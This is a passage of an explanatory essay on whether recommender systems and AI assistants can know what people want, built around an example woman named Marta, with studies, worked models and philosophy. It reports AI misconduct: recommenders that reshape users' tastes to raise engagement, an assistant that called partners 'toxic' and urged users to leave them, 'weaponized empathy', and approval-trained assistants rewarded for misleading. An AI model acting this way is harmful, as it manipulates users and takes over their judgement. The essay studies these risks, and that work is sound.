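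People paid to use their phones less still used them less weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Optional time limits reduced use by about 16%. People who want only what they choose in the moment would have no reason to set such limits. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

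Participants also predicted how much they would use their phones in later weeks. Their guesses were close but tended to be slightly too low, even after they had seen their earlier totals. The economists interpreted this as a sign that people were partly unaware of their lack of self-control. But people roughly foresaw the hours they would spend and, given the means, tried to prevent some of them, so most of the problem was not ignorance. A system that forecast Marta's screen time to the minute would add little to what she already knew, and its accuracy would not show whether she approved.

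### Platforms that ask their users

Since 2025 several companies and research groups have tried to rank recommendations by what users say. Kuaishou trained its ranking partly on the rare answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Li and colleagues tested the new ranking for seven days on about 5% of traffic in two parts of the app. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

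Here satisfaction and viewing increased together, so what people endorse and what keeps them watching can coincide. But the satisfaction question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who leave sooner never see it. It also covers only one video at a time, so Marta could truthfully say she was satisfied with each of forty videos and still regret the evening.

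Meta has taken a similar approach to Reels, Facebook's short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen users "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model based on the answers increased engagement, satisfaction and the share of users who return. According to Social Media Today, Meta's recommendations matched users' "true interests" 48.3% of the time before the change and more than 70% after it, though another report gives the later figure as 63.2%. Here "true interests" means what users told Meta's survey, so the improvement depends on treating them as the authority on their own interests.

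Instagram now also shows users a list of the interests its system has inferred and lets them delete or add entries. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) had 393 people rate 7,261 such entries. The participants accepted about 88.5% as accurate. For most of the entries they rejected, the system had recorded their behaviour correctly but misjudged what it meant. In 41% of rejections, they had watched such videos without being interested in the subject, and in another 29% the interest had been a passing one.

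Adding an interest to the list changes what people see. The average user received a matching video the same day for about 80% of newly added interests. In a randomised test, Guo and colleagues switched off all the parts of the system that act on declared interests, and same-day delivery fell by 33.5 percentage points. The ordinary ranking would have supplied some of those videos anyway but missed many of the interests people had declared.

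People often leave things out when they state their wishes, as in the lottery experiments, and *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports a similar gap for feeds. Its remedy is an interview in which a language model suggests refinements and asks about borderline cases. Among participants, 48% preferred the feed made with the interview, 29% preferred the one made without it, and 23% had no preference. The preference for the interview feed was strongest among people whose first descriptions had left out their more unusual tastes.

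Users also forget to use their feed controls. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that adjusts a short-video feed according to users' reflections as they watch. The comparison group had to adjust their feeds by hand and did so fewer than two times on average, although their feeds fitted their preferences less well than the tool users' feeds did. Not touching the controls is therefore poor evidence that someone likes their feed. People with the tool also felt more in control (5.28 versus 4.19 on the study's scale).

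*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) is larger than any of the academic studies above, but it tested rankings that researchers designed to benefit society, for example by reducing political polarisation, rather than to match what each user wanted. It assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to one of these rankings or to the platform's own for six months. Even if these rankings fully succeeded, that would not show that their designers knew what was good for any participant better than the participant did.

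### How minutes can rise while value falls

In 2022 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a model of why engagement misleads even a well-meaning company. They divide the user into a fast, impulsive part and a slow, deliberate part, a distinction borrowed from psychology. The deliberate part decides whether to open the app. After each item, the impulsive part may continue to the next one, and the deliberate part can close the app only when the impulsive part does not continue.

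This example uses a simplified version of the model with invented numbers. Marta opens an app of one-minute videos in the evening. By her own judgement, an interesting video is worth 3 points to her. She loses 1 point for each minute she watches, because she could have been sketching a garden. After each video there is a 10% chance that she has had enough, and from then on the videos are worth nothing to her but she still loses a point for each one she watches.

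On average, she watches 10 videos before she has had enough, and gains 2 points from each, or 20 in all. If her deliberate part were always in charge, she would stop there. But after each video there is also a chance, h, that her impulsive part carries on regardless. This adds h / (1 − h) wasted minutes on average, so:

minutes = 10 + h / (1 − h)

value = 20 − h / (1 − h)

| Chance that the impulsive part carries on | Minutes per evening | Value by Marta's own judgement |
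|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 19 |
| 90% | 19 | 11 |
| 95% | 29 | 1 |
| 96% | 34 if she opens the app | −4 if she opens the app |

If a company made its videos harder to leave, Marta's viewing time would nearly triple, from 11 minutes to 29, while almost all the value disappeared. At 96%, the app is no longer worth opening. If she foresees this, she deletes it and her viewing time drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the model can explain the familiar pattern in which a platform's changes steadily raise engagement until people suddenly quit.

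Watch time can also rise because the videos get better. Suppose the company finds better videos, so that the chance that Marta has had enough after each one falls from 10% to 5%, while h stays at 50%. She watches 20 interesting videos and wastes one minute, for a total of 21 minutes and 39 points. The company sees about the same watch time as in the 19-minute evening in the table, which was worth only 11 points, so it could sincerely try to make her happy and still choose the worse evening.

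The model assumes that Marta knows how likely she is to keep scrolling. If she believes the chance is 95% when it is 96%, she expects to gain a point every evening but actually loses four, so she keeps opening the app. Participants in the phone experiment made small errors in the same direction.

In the model, Marta opens the app deliberately, so her opening it is better evidence of what she values than the time she then spends on it. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) similarly suggests that designers could observe behaviour over a longer period to move algorithms from what people want in the moment towards what they think they should do. This would help less if people open apps as thoughtlessly as they scroll, and opening is probably not always deliberate, since people sometimes unlock a phone to check the time and end up watching videos.

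### Working back from behaviour to wants

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan later joined the economist Jens Ludwig in naming the general difficulty the inversion problem. A designer wants to know a person's state of mind, such as what they prefer, but has data only on behaviour and must infer one from the other. Recommender systems commonly skip this step and treat a predicted click as a preference. Ludwig and colleagues find the same mistake outside social media, for example when a company trains software to copy a radiologist's diagnoses. The software learns what radiologists conclude in the moment, including when they are tired, although the company wanted it to learn their considered judgement.

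More data of the same kind improves the prediction without solving this problem. With ten million clicks, a system can predict almost perfectly which headlines people will click when bored, but those clicks reflect boredom as much as interest. The same behaviour can also come from motives that outsiders would want to tell apart. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of someone who puts career before relationships, a choice that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or pressure from others. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) presents evidence that people also change their behaviour to influence what they will see later, so their clicks partly reflect what they believe about the algorithm. Marta might skip a film she would enjoy because she doesn't want a week of similar ones.

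Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that if a person may be irrational in unknown ways, no amount of observation, in any number of situations, can separate the person's motives. They describe a person by what the person wants and by a "planner" that turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

Suppose an observer knows exactly what Marta would do in every possible situation, and that in all of them she stays at the payroll office. These descriptions fit equally well:

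- She wants to stay, and chooses perfectly.
- She wants to leave, and fear stops her every time.
- She wants to leave, and always picks the option that is worst by her own standards.
- She wants nothing in particular, and acts from habit.

For any set of wants, there is a planner that ignores them and produces Marta's actual behaviour. Combined with this planner, the wants fit everything she does, so her behaviour alone can't rule out any set of wants. Experiments don't help either, because the planner reproduces what she would do in any experiment.

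Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, isn't enough to find the true description of a person. Two of the simplest descriptions of Marta are that she always does exactly what she wants and that she always does the opposite. A true description of a human being, with particular fears and lapses, is more complicated than either, so simplicity gives no reason to choose it.

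They conclude that an observer has to assume what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, because no amount of behaviour can settle this. Edelman and colleagues reach a similar view from economics. Economists who correct choices for bias or addiction have to decide what full information is and which circumstances distort a choice, and preference data don't settle either question.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that others can know what Marta wants. People judge each other's wants every day by assuming that others mostly pursue what they care about, that regret often marks a mistake, and that sincere statements are usually true. Her brother needs such assumptions as much as a recommender system does. Her words are behaviour too, and an observer who didn't presume she was sincere could learn no more from them than from her clicks. First-person authority is such a presumption,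 so an outsider who uses what Marta says to interpret what she does, as Kuaishou and Meta do with their user surveys, is already relying on her authority.

### Systems that change the preferences they serve

The discussion so far has assumed that users' wants are fixed, but a recommender may change them. Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter study, and other researchers argued in a 2022 paper that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to shift people's preferences towards those that are easiest to satisfy.

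A made-up example shows how this could happen. Marta rates garden videos 6 out of 10 and videos about celebrity feuds 2. Two evenings of feud videos would change her tastes, and she would then rate feuds 9 and gardens 1. The system plans ten evenings of videos to maximize the total of the ratings she gives each evening.

| | Ten evenings of gardens | Ten evenings of feuds |
|---|---|---|
| By her ratings at the time | 60 | 76 |
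| By her original tastes | 60 | 20 |
| By her changed tastes | 10 | 90 |

The system would choose feuds, because two dull evenings at 2 points each and eight evenings at 9 points each total 76. Each set of tastes favours a different feed, and the totals don't show which set should count. The system would also have become better at predicting Marta without learning anything about what she wanted at the start.

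Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate such shifts before releasing a system. They train a model on records of how users' tastes changed and use it to forecast how a new recommender would change them. They then penalise the recommender for pushing tastes outside a range they regard as safe, such as the changes that would have happened without it. In simulations, the penalised systems avoided manipulating users' tastes and still held their interest.

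*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which a system that pushes certain items aggressively leads users to prefer a narrower and narrower set. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives a method for recommending items while keeping a person's preferences nearly unchanged, provided the system knows their initial preferences and has varied enough items to choose from.

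Leaving preferences alone is not obviously the right aim, though. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people form preferences by acting, choosing and using tools, so there may be no untouched preferences to return to. Marta might never have considered a career in garden design if she hadn't seen a video about it, and few people would call that influence harmful. An assistant may shape what people say they want in the same way when it asks them to describe it.

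In 2024 Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for a system whose users' preferences change, such as serving the user's initial preferences. Every goal either allowed influence that people would object to or made the system so cautious that it could hardly help anyone. They concluded there may be no straightforward solution.

It is less clear how often platforms change what people want. The formal results depend on assumptions about how tastes develop, and Carroll's group tested its method in simulation. Milli and colleagues note that other research has not found lasting changes in users' beliefs from social media ranking. Those studies mostly concerned political attitudes and ran for weeks or months, so they don't rule out slower changes in taste.

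### What clicks can expose

All of this makes people's behaviour seem less reliable than their stated preferences, but economists have traditionally thought the opposite. Reading serious journalism takes twenty minutes, while saying that one wants it takes almost no effort, and a person may say so to impress a researcher or to feel better about themselves.

Instagram's figures give this view some support. Guo and colleagues looked at users who had declared an interest and compared the videos that matched it with the other videos in their feeds. Users liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. They were also much more likely to tap a button asking for more videos of that kind than one asking for fewer. But on average they spent 10% less time on each matching video, and they skipped it within three seconds slightly more often.

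The declared interests may have been partly aspirations. Alternatively, the system may have chosen worse videos for those interests, since it often had little behavioural data on newly declared ones, or the videos may have been shorter. Users weren't randomly assigned to see matching videos, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

A click record can still reveal something a person has not admitted. Suppose Marta adds "running a small business" to her interests. She likes the videos about invoices and tax returns but skips nearly all of them after a few seconds, while she watches videos about planting to the end every night. Her brother could reasonably suspect that she wants to make gardens but not run a garden business, which matters a great deal if she is planning to start one. If asked, she would have sincerely said she was interested in both.

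People's explanations for the gap can also be self-serving. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Of the 38 who met the study's conditions, 34 said they wanted better news sources than the ones they engaged with in a mock feed. The researchers interviewed 20 of these people, who mostly blamed the platforms' algorithms for the gap. They may have been partly right, given what Milli and Epstein found. But people still choose whether to engage with the posts they see, and blaming the algorithm is also more comfortable, much like the excuses Goodin expected from weak-willed people.

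The researchers then asked the same people to build a news feed for an imagined person, partly so they would be less tempted to give answers that made them look good. The participants chose more reliable and varied sources than an engagement-based feed would have, and balanced these with entertaining posts that suited the person. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence of the values that should guide feeds. But the participants were choosing for somebody else's good, which is easier than reading things like long articles about the budget themselves.

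Endorsement can go wrong in other ways too. In the Twitter study, the tweets people said they wanted to see included fewer from their political opponents. Someone who values being well informed might be better off with a feed that annoyed them more. A desire theorist could say this person would choose that feed if they had thought it through, but neither their clicks nor their survey answers would show it.

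Clicks and statements can both mislead, so it may help to let people compare them. Brown argues that recommendations, like a friend's remarks, can improve self-understanding by leading people to question who they are. A mother might ask a son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about giving bad news several times a month, and he could learn something about himself from his reaction. Brown adds that a recommendation is most useful when people know why they received it. If Marta's app explained that it showed her planting videos because she finished them and skipped the ones about tax, she could ask herself whether business bores her or she is only tired in the evenings. Without that explanation, she might wrongly conclude that the app had detected a talent for planting.

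## Assistants that learn about their users through conversation

A video app can record that Marta skips films about tax returns, but not that they remind her of the payroll office. If she tells an assistant this, it learns both what she does and why. People can also talk to an assistant about decisions that leave no clicks, such as whether to resign.

### From chats to a user model

The language model behind an assistant does not normally change between conversations. The assistant's model of the user is mostly text stored by separate software. In a common design, this software condenses past chats into short notes, such as "works in hospital payroll" or "finds month-end stressful". When Marta writes again, the software picks out notes that are recent, seem important or resemble her new message, and gives them to the language model before it answers. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and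 colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT's Memory feature as an example of a service that learns about people as they use it.

An assistant's notes on a user can go beyond facts. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes Day, a chatbot that researchers built to study how people experience AI companions. Day kept a profile of each user, observations about how they communicated, memories sorted by category, and goals for the conversation. Half of the 22 participants in one study thought Day had an agenda of its own, and its instructions did tell it to bring up new topics to learn more about its "friend". The topics a chatbot raises affect what it records about a person.

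Stated reasons help with the inversion problem of inferring wants from behaviour. If Marta says "I'm scared of telling my manager," an observer who trusts her can rule out contentment as her reason for staying. But a reason can be sincere and wrong, as the stocking experiment showed. People also tell an assistant about only some parts of their lives. If Marta uses hers mostly for work emails, it will learn a lot about her payroll job and hardly anything about her gardening.

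### Inferring motives from a screen

Zhao and colleagues tried to infer people's motives from what they did on their computers. Their software took screenshots as people typed and clicked, and a language model turned these into plain observations. A second model grouped each day's observations and proposed a motive behind each group, then repeated the process on the daily results to find motives that recurred over several days. One observation can support several proposed motives, so the links form a web, which the researchers call a lattice.

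In one example of the method, a researcher called Amy asks ChatGPT to make a paper more theoretical, then rejects the draft as too pretentious. She also keeps adjusting its text to match her own tone. The software infers that she wants to write faster with AI but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice. After more sessions, it also infers that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible.

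In the first test, nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days. They then rated statements about themselves, some from the new method and some from an earlier one that mostly reports facts. The earlier method reported that one participant used a timer website during work sessions. The new method suggested that using such tools showed an intention to work, but that the participant often used them only after tasks had piled up.

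On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the inferred motives 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, and the factual statements −0.37. They rated the motives somewhat less accurate than the statements (1.30 against 1.72), but with 174 ratings in all, this difference could be due to chance. One person in a later test said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion.

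People can find a description of themselves striking because it would fit almost anybody. The statement that a student puts off hard work by preparing for it, for example, would fit many students. Both kinds of statement came from the participant's own screen, so the test can't show how many strangers would have accepted them. The test again relies on people's own judgement, and here they were judging a flattering or unsettling story about their motives, which is harder to check than whether they use a timer.

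Some of the software's mistakes were about values. It described one participant's evenings cooking with friends as a problem because they were in tension with his research. He agreed that there was a tension but didn't think it was a problem, though he briefly wondered whether his life was "in disarray because I cook too much". The software had his calendar roughly right but judged it by someone else's priorities, as Mill expected outsiders to do. Its portrait of another participant was skewed because it had data only from her spring break.

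In a second test, 12 other people rated proposals for how an AI agent might help with their current tasks. Half of the 140 proposals drew on the inferred motives and half only on the task. For a student writing a report, the proposal based only on the task was to provide an outline. The one based on her motives was to divide the work into small steps with scheduled breaks, because her records suggested that she turned to social media when she felt unsure. Participants rated both kinds as equally useful in the moment (4.87 out of 7), but thought the motive-based proposals better addressed their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84).

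These were ratings of proposals, so they don't show that the breaks made anyone work better or feel happier. Still, a system that had only logged her behaviour might have learned to serve her more social media. Zhao and colleagues recognise that acting on inferred needs risks paternalism, and suggest that people edit the proposals before an agent carries them out.

### A portrait of someone's values

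*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between an assistant's account of people's values and the accounts people give themselves. Over roughly a month, 20 people chatted with Day, an assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Participants thought of the chats as casual conversation, and Day's instructions did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages and spent more than three hours chatting about things like work, dinner plans, video games and family.

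Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire with 57 descriptions of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy. They rated how much each description was like them, from 1 to 6. Three items measure each of 19 values, including achievement, tradition and care for nature. The researchers asked participants to describe themselves as they were, not as they would like to be. An AI model then read each person's chats and answered the same items on that person's behalf.

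The correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. The AI gave exactly the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would be within a point of each other 44% of the time (16 of the 36 possible pairs). Real answers also bunch together, which makes a match within one point even more likely.

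When the AI rated how much people valued forming their own ideas, it was within a point of the person's own rating 74.6% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.01. Presumably almost everyone said they valued thinking for themselves, so the AI could score well without learning anything about the individual. Kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). In general, the AI overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition and power.

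Each participant then saw two charts of their values, one from their questionnaire and one from the AI, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the questionnaire chart and five preferred the AI's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the questions. Another said Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she would answer more like the AI if she took the questionnaire again. For these two, the AI's chart was arguably better than the questionnaire chart, though it only corrected how they had filled in the form.

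The researchers had also tested how well AI could speak for people. Participants rated answers to questions such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, again without knowing where each answer came from. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, answers based on a person's chats scored 77 and those based on their questionnaire scored 73. Answers from a character with randomly chosen values scored 51, and those meant to express the opposite of the person's values scored 35. The random character's answers scored about two-thirds as high as the best ones, partly because they were pleasant and general.

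The participants were aged 20 to 29, comfortable with technology and recruited through the researchers' networks. No friends filled in the questionnaire on the participants' behalf, so the study can't show whether the AI learned more from a month of chatting as Day than a person would have learned from a month of friendship. Yun and colleagues conclude that, as of late 2025, AI could not yet know people's values better than the people themselves did.

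### When the portrait changes the person

Participants could also read the AI's reasoning for each answer, and some changed their minds about themselves as they read. These are five of the larger disagreements:

| What the item asked about | AI's score | Person's score | Reaction to the AI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the country to be secure and stable | 2 | 5 | Decided the AI was right |
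| Caring for nature | 2 | 5 | Thought it fair, since she did little about it |
| Wanting to be wealthy | 2 | 5 | Laughed, because the evidence was a cheap kebab lunch |
| Wanting never to be shamed | 6 | 3 | Said she doesn't care what others think of her |
| Wanting power over what people do | 5 | 2 | Rejected it as overstated |

In the first case, the AI had no evidence of the participant's view on national security. He had never mentioned the subject, and the AI treated his silence as indifference. It explained that he didn't really think about it, and he replied, "Wait, this one is really true." But people can value something without thinking about it, as most people value clean water. He may have learned something about himself, or the AI's fluent wording may have persuaded him to drop a view he held, and his reply would have been the same either way.

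The second participant said she cared about nature but did little for it, and she could see why someone might call that not caring much. Her feelings had not changed, but her idea of what counts as valuing something had, so her score would change if she took the questionnaire again.

A portrait that looks accurate can therefore create some of the agreement used to measure its accuracy. Suppose an assistant describes Marta in 50 statements and she agrees with 30. It then explains the other 20, and she comes to agree with five more. A company that asks her afterwards will report that the portrait is 70% accurate, although the figure was 60% before she read the explanations. The higher figure is better if the explanations reminded her of things she had overlooked. But if she agreed because they were well written, the portrait is no more accurate than before, and her view of herself has moved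 towards it.

Her agreement alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. Researchers could test this by secretly adding false statements, with equally fluent reasons, to some people's portraits. If people accepted the false statements as often as the true ones, their agreement would mostly reflect persuasion. The experiment with swapped photographs suggests that some people would accept them, since most participants defended a choice they had not made. Yun and colleagues used no false explanations, and they acknowledge that their results may overestimate how readily people accept such portraits that come without reasons.

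An assistant's portrait of a user can also change what the user does next. If the notes describe Marta as someone who values security, the assistant may answer her questions about work with pension advice. She then talks more about pensions, and the notes record it. Formal models of recommender systems describe a similar loop, but an assistant also gives people words to describe themselves. Yun and colleagues worry that a portrait made at a bad time, such as during one participant's exams, could turn a passing mood into a lasting trait. It is partly a philosophical question whether someone who accepts such a portrait is mistaken about themselves.

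Yun and colleagues also point out that an AI could mirror a person's values perfectly and still act against their interests, so Mill's claim about caring would still stand. They call this danger "weaponized empathy", where a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to influence them instead of supporting them. For example, a salesman who knows that Marta values independence could sell her a franchise by describing it as a way to be independent.

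### Handing over the judgement

Some people ask an assistant to judge their lives for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, no researcher read individual users' conversations. One Claude model filtered out plainly irrelevant ones, such as coding help, and a stronger model rated the rest. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

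The ratings covered three ways a conversation could leave someone less in charge of their life. Anthropic's own summary of the research illustrates them with a person deciding whether to quit a job, so they fit Marta well. The assistant might distort her beliefs by giving her false ideas about whether she is suited to other work. It might distort her value judgements by leading her to put status or salary ahead of the creative work she actually cares about. Or it might distort her actions by writing a letter that doesn't express her real motives, and she might send it unchanged.

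| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For value judgements, the potential for distortion is mild when someone occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion but keeps the final say, moderate when they regularly use it to decide what is right or wrong, and severe when they systematically hand over moral judgement. About one conversation in 50 had at least mild potential, and about one in 190 had moderate or severe potential. Most people were using Claude for other things, and software development alone came up in about 40% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

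In the moderate and severe cases about value judgements, users nearly always asked Claude whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or what they should do, and they rarely argued with the answer. After hearing only one side, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told people to leave them. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgement, with Claude going along instead of redirecting them.

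These figures count conversations that could distort someone's judgement. Most may have done no harm, just as a patient can rely on a good doctor's judgement without being harmed. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm, such as users saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of the conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%, but no sign of distorted value judgements. They caution that people who regret following advice may never come back to say so, and that others may not notice their judgement has shifted.

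To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted, but above average when a user had come to believe something false.

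The drop in ratings is partly a result of the method, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that people regret handing over their judgement. The researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of distorted judgements and actions, so unhappy users were bound to be overrepresented. Someone who left a partner on Claude's advice and was glad of it would probably not have been counted. The ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because those users were still satisfied. People can evidently approve of an exchange that has misled them, and a company that trained its assistant on that approval would be rewarding it for misleading them.

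The study can't test whether Claude judged people's lives better or worse than they did. Sharma and colleagues assume that values are personal and that people have to discover their own. They define a distorted judgement as one that is not true to the person's values, so their framework relies on something close to the best-judge premise. Because they couldn't observe those values, they measured potential distortion. The evidence comes from one company's assistant, rated by another of that company's models.

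### What companies train assistants to do

How an assistant responds to a request for a verdict depends on its training. Companies write documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and use them to generate some of the training data. They also use people's ratings, often to train a preference model that scores possible answers. The ratings can conflict with the documents if users prefer answers that make their decisions for them.

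Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over a person's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each and used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the best from larger and larger groups of them. The size of the group barely changed how often the selected answer took over the person's judgement, so this kind of training neither encouraged the habit much nor removed it. Anthropic says that its assistants learn to give balanced advice on personal matters but that no training is completely effective.

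The ideal answer is also unclear. When a user asked for a value judgement, this test counted a direct answer as disempowering, but not refusing, asking for consent or turning the question back to the user's own values. But if Marta asks whether leaving the payroll office would be selfish, and the assistant withholds its opinion to protect her independence, it is steering her for her own good without her agreement. By Mill's standard, which allows even unasked-for advice, the assistant respects her more by answering frankly, with reasons she can dispute, than by politely refusing.

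The test's grader sometimes treated two answers with identical advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Marta might find the phrase reassuring, but it doesn't help her judge whether the advice fits her life.

### What trials can add

People can want something more without liking it more. Marta might open her assistant every evening while enjoying it less each week. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how people's preferences for an AI change as they get used to it. In their randomised trial, people talked to an AI in 20 daily sessions.

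The researchers used steering vectors, which adjust a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait, to vary how much the AI sought a relationship with the user. Some participants got a version that sought one, to varying degrees, and others got a version that avoided one. The trial also varied whether the AI was personalised and whether the conversations were emotional or political. Because participants were assigned to an AI at random, a difference between the groups can't come from lonelier people choosing a warmer assistant, as it could in the Claude conversations.

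According to Sharma and colleagues, the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological or social health. They also report that in a second randomised trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but saw no discernible long-term benefit to their well-being. If these findings are right, the fact that people return to an assistant or follow its suggestions is poor evidence that it knows what is good for them. These results are averages, though, so a few people may have gained a lot from advice that did nothing for most.

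Suppose an assistant tells Marta that she values security more than independence, and a month later she agrees. An interviewer could ask what changed her mind, and might learn that she had been thinking about her mother's debts. But her explanation could be plausible and still wrong, and a study that takes hours per person will usually have few participants. Researchers could use logs to count how many people ask an assistant about their own values and how many accept the answer when no researcher is watching, but logs seldom include what users thought beforehand or did later. To test whether the assistant caused the change, a trial could randomly give some people a true description of themselves, some an altered one and some none.

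Even that trial would need a way to measure whether believing the portrait had left Marta better off. If the researchers asked her a year later, her answer might reflect changes in her that the portrait had helped cause.

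## Whether knowing what one values differs in kind from being predicted

The studies of digital twins, recommenders and assistants treated what a person wants as a fact that both the person and a system could try to discover. Some philosophers think this misdescribes how people know their own minds. If they are right, a system could predict all of Marta's choices without knowing what she values in the way she does.

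### What a forecast leaves unanswered

Suppose a friend asks Marta whether she wants to leave the payroll office. She will probably think about the month-end rush, the pension and the colleagues who want their gardens redone. She is unlikely to review evidence about herself, such as how often she has complained this year. An argument that her answer differs in kind from a forecast begins here:

1. To answer whether she wants to leave, Marta usually considers the job and the alternatives, not evidence about herself.
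2. By weighing them up she partly settles what she wants, so her answer is partly a decision.
3. A forecast of what she will do is evidence about her, however accurate it is.
4. Evidence about what she will do gives her no reason to leave or to stay.
5. So a forecast doesn't answer the question she was considering, and a more accurate forecast answers it no better.

The philosopher Richard Moran's *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004) supports the first two steps by distinguishing theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. "What is it that I feel about him?" is theoretical because the feeling already exists and the person has to discover it. "What am I going to do now?" is deliberative because the person answers it by deciding. The same words can express either kind of question. If Marta says "I don't know what I want," she may suspect that she has a settled wish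 she can't identify, or she may still be choosing.

Beliefs work in a similar way. In a well-known example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gareth Evans observed that people answer the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" by thinking about the world, as they would if someone asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because the person seems to look through the question about their mind. Moran denies that logic guarantees transparency, since people sometimes have to learn from evidence what they believe. But someone who can answer in this way takes responsibility for what the belief is. Moran calls such an answer an avowal, and thinks this responsibility gives it an authority that no one else's description of the belief can have.

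Now suppose that an assistant with a year of Marta's messages forecasts in January a 90% chance that she will still be in the payroll office in June. What she can do with this number depends on what went into it. Say the system gives her an 80% chance of deciding to stay and a 20% chance of deciding to leave, and expects that if she decides to leave, she will lose her nerve half the time:

chance of staying = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90

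The 80% is a forecast of the decision she is trying to make, so she can't use it as a premise. If she reasoned "I will probably decide to stay, so I'll stay," she would be deciding without thinking about the job. The 50% is more useful. She can see from it that she may back out of a decision to leave, so she could hand in written notice early or ask a friend to hold her to a date. Once she has decided to leave, the 90% is out of date, because her chance of staying is now 50%.

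The fourth step needs weakening, though, because a forecast can point towards a reason even if it isn't one itself. If the 80% came from hundreds of people with similar records who considered a similar move and decided against it, they may have noticed something Marta has missed, such as how little work garden designers get in winter. The forecast would then be a hint about the job, much as another woman's rating was a hint about the man in the speed-dating study. But Marta would need to know what they noticed, and the percentage doesn't include that. If most of them stayed because they were afraid, their decisions are no evidence that staying is wise.

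### Agentialism and its rival

The argument depends on agentialism, the view that people know their own attitudes partly by making up their minds, not only by gathering evidence about themselves. Agentialists hold that believing and intending are things people do and are responsible for, unlike itches and tickles, which happen to them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts of how people know their own minds. Tyler Burge starts from people's obligation to keep their beliefs consistent and in line with the evidence. They can't do this without relying on judgements about which beliefs they have, so they are entitled to rely on those judgements. Richard Moran argues that nobody could reason without assuming that their reasons shape their attitudes, which entitles people to answer questions about what they believe by considering the reasons for believing it. Victoria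 McGeer argues that someone who says "I want to go to the beach" makes a commitment to act accordingly when the chance comes, so people predict themselves well partly because they make their predictions come true.

McGeer's version fits Marta's case best, since career plans depend heavily on following through. If she tells her friend that she wants to leave, she takes on a small obligation to look for a way to do so or to say that she has changed her mind. A system that forecasts her resignation takes on no such obligation.

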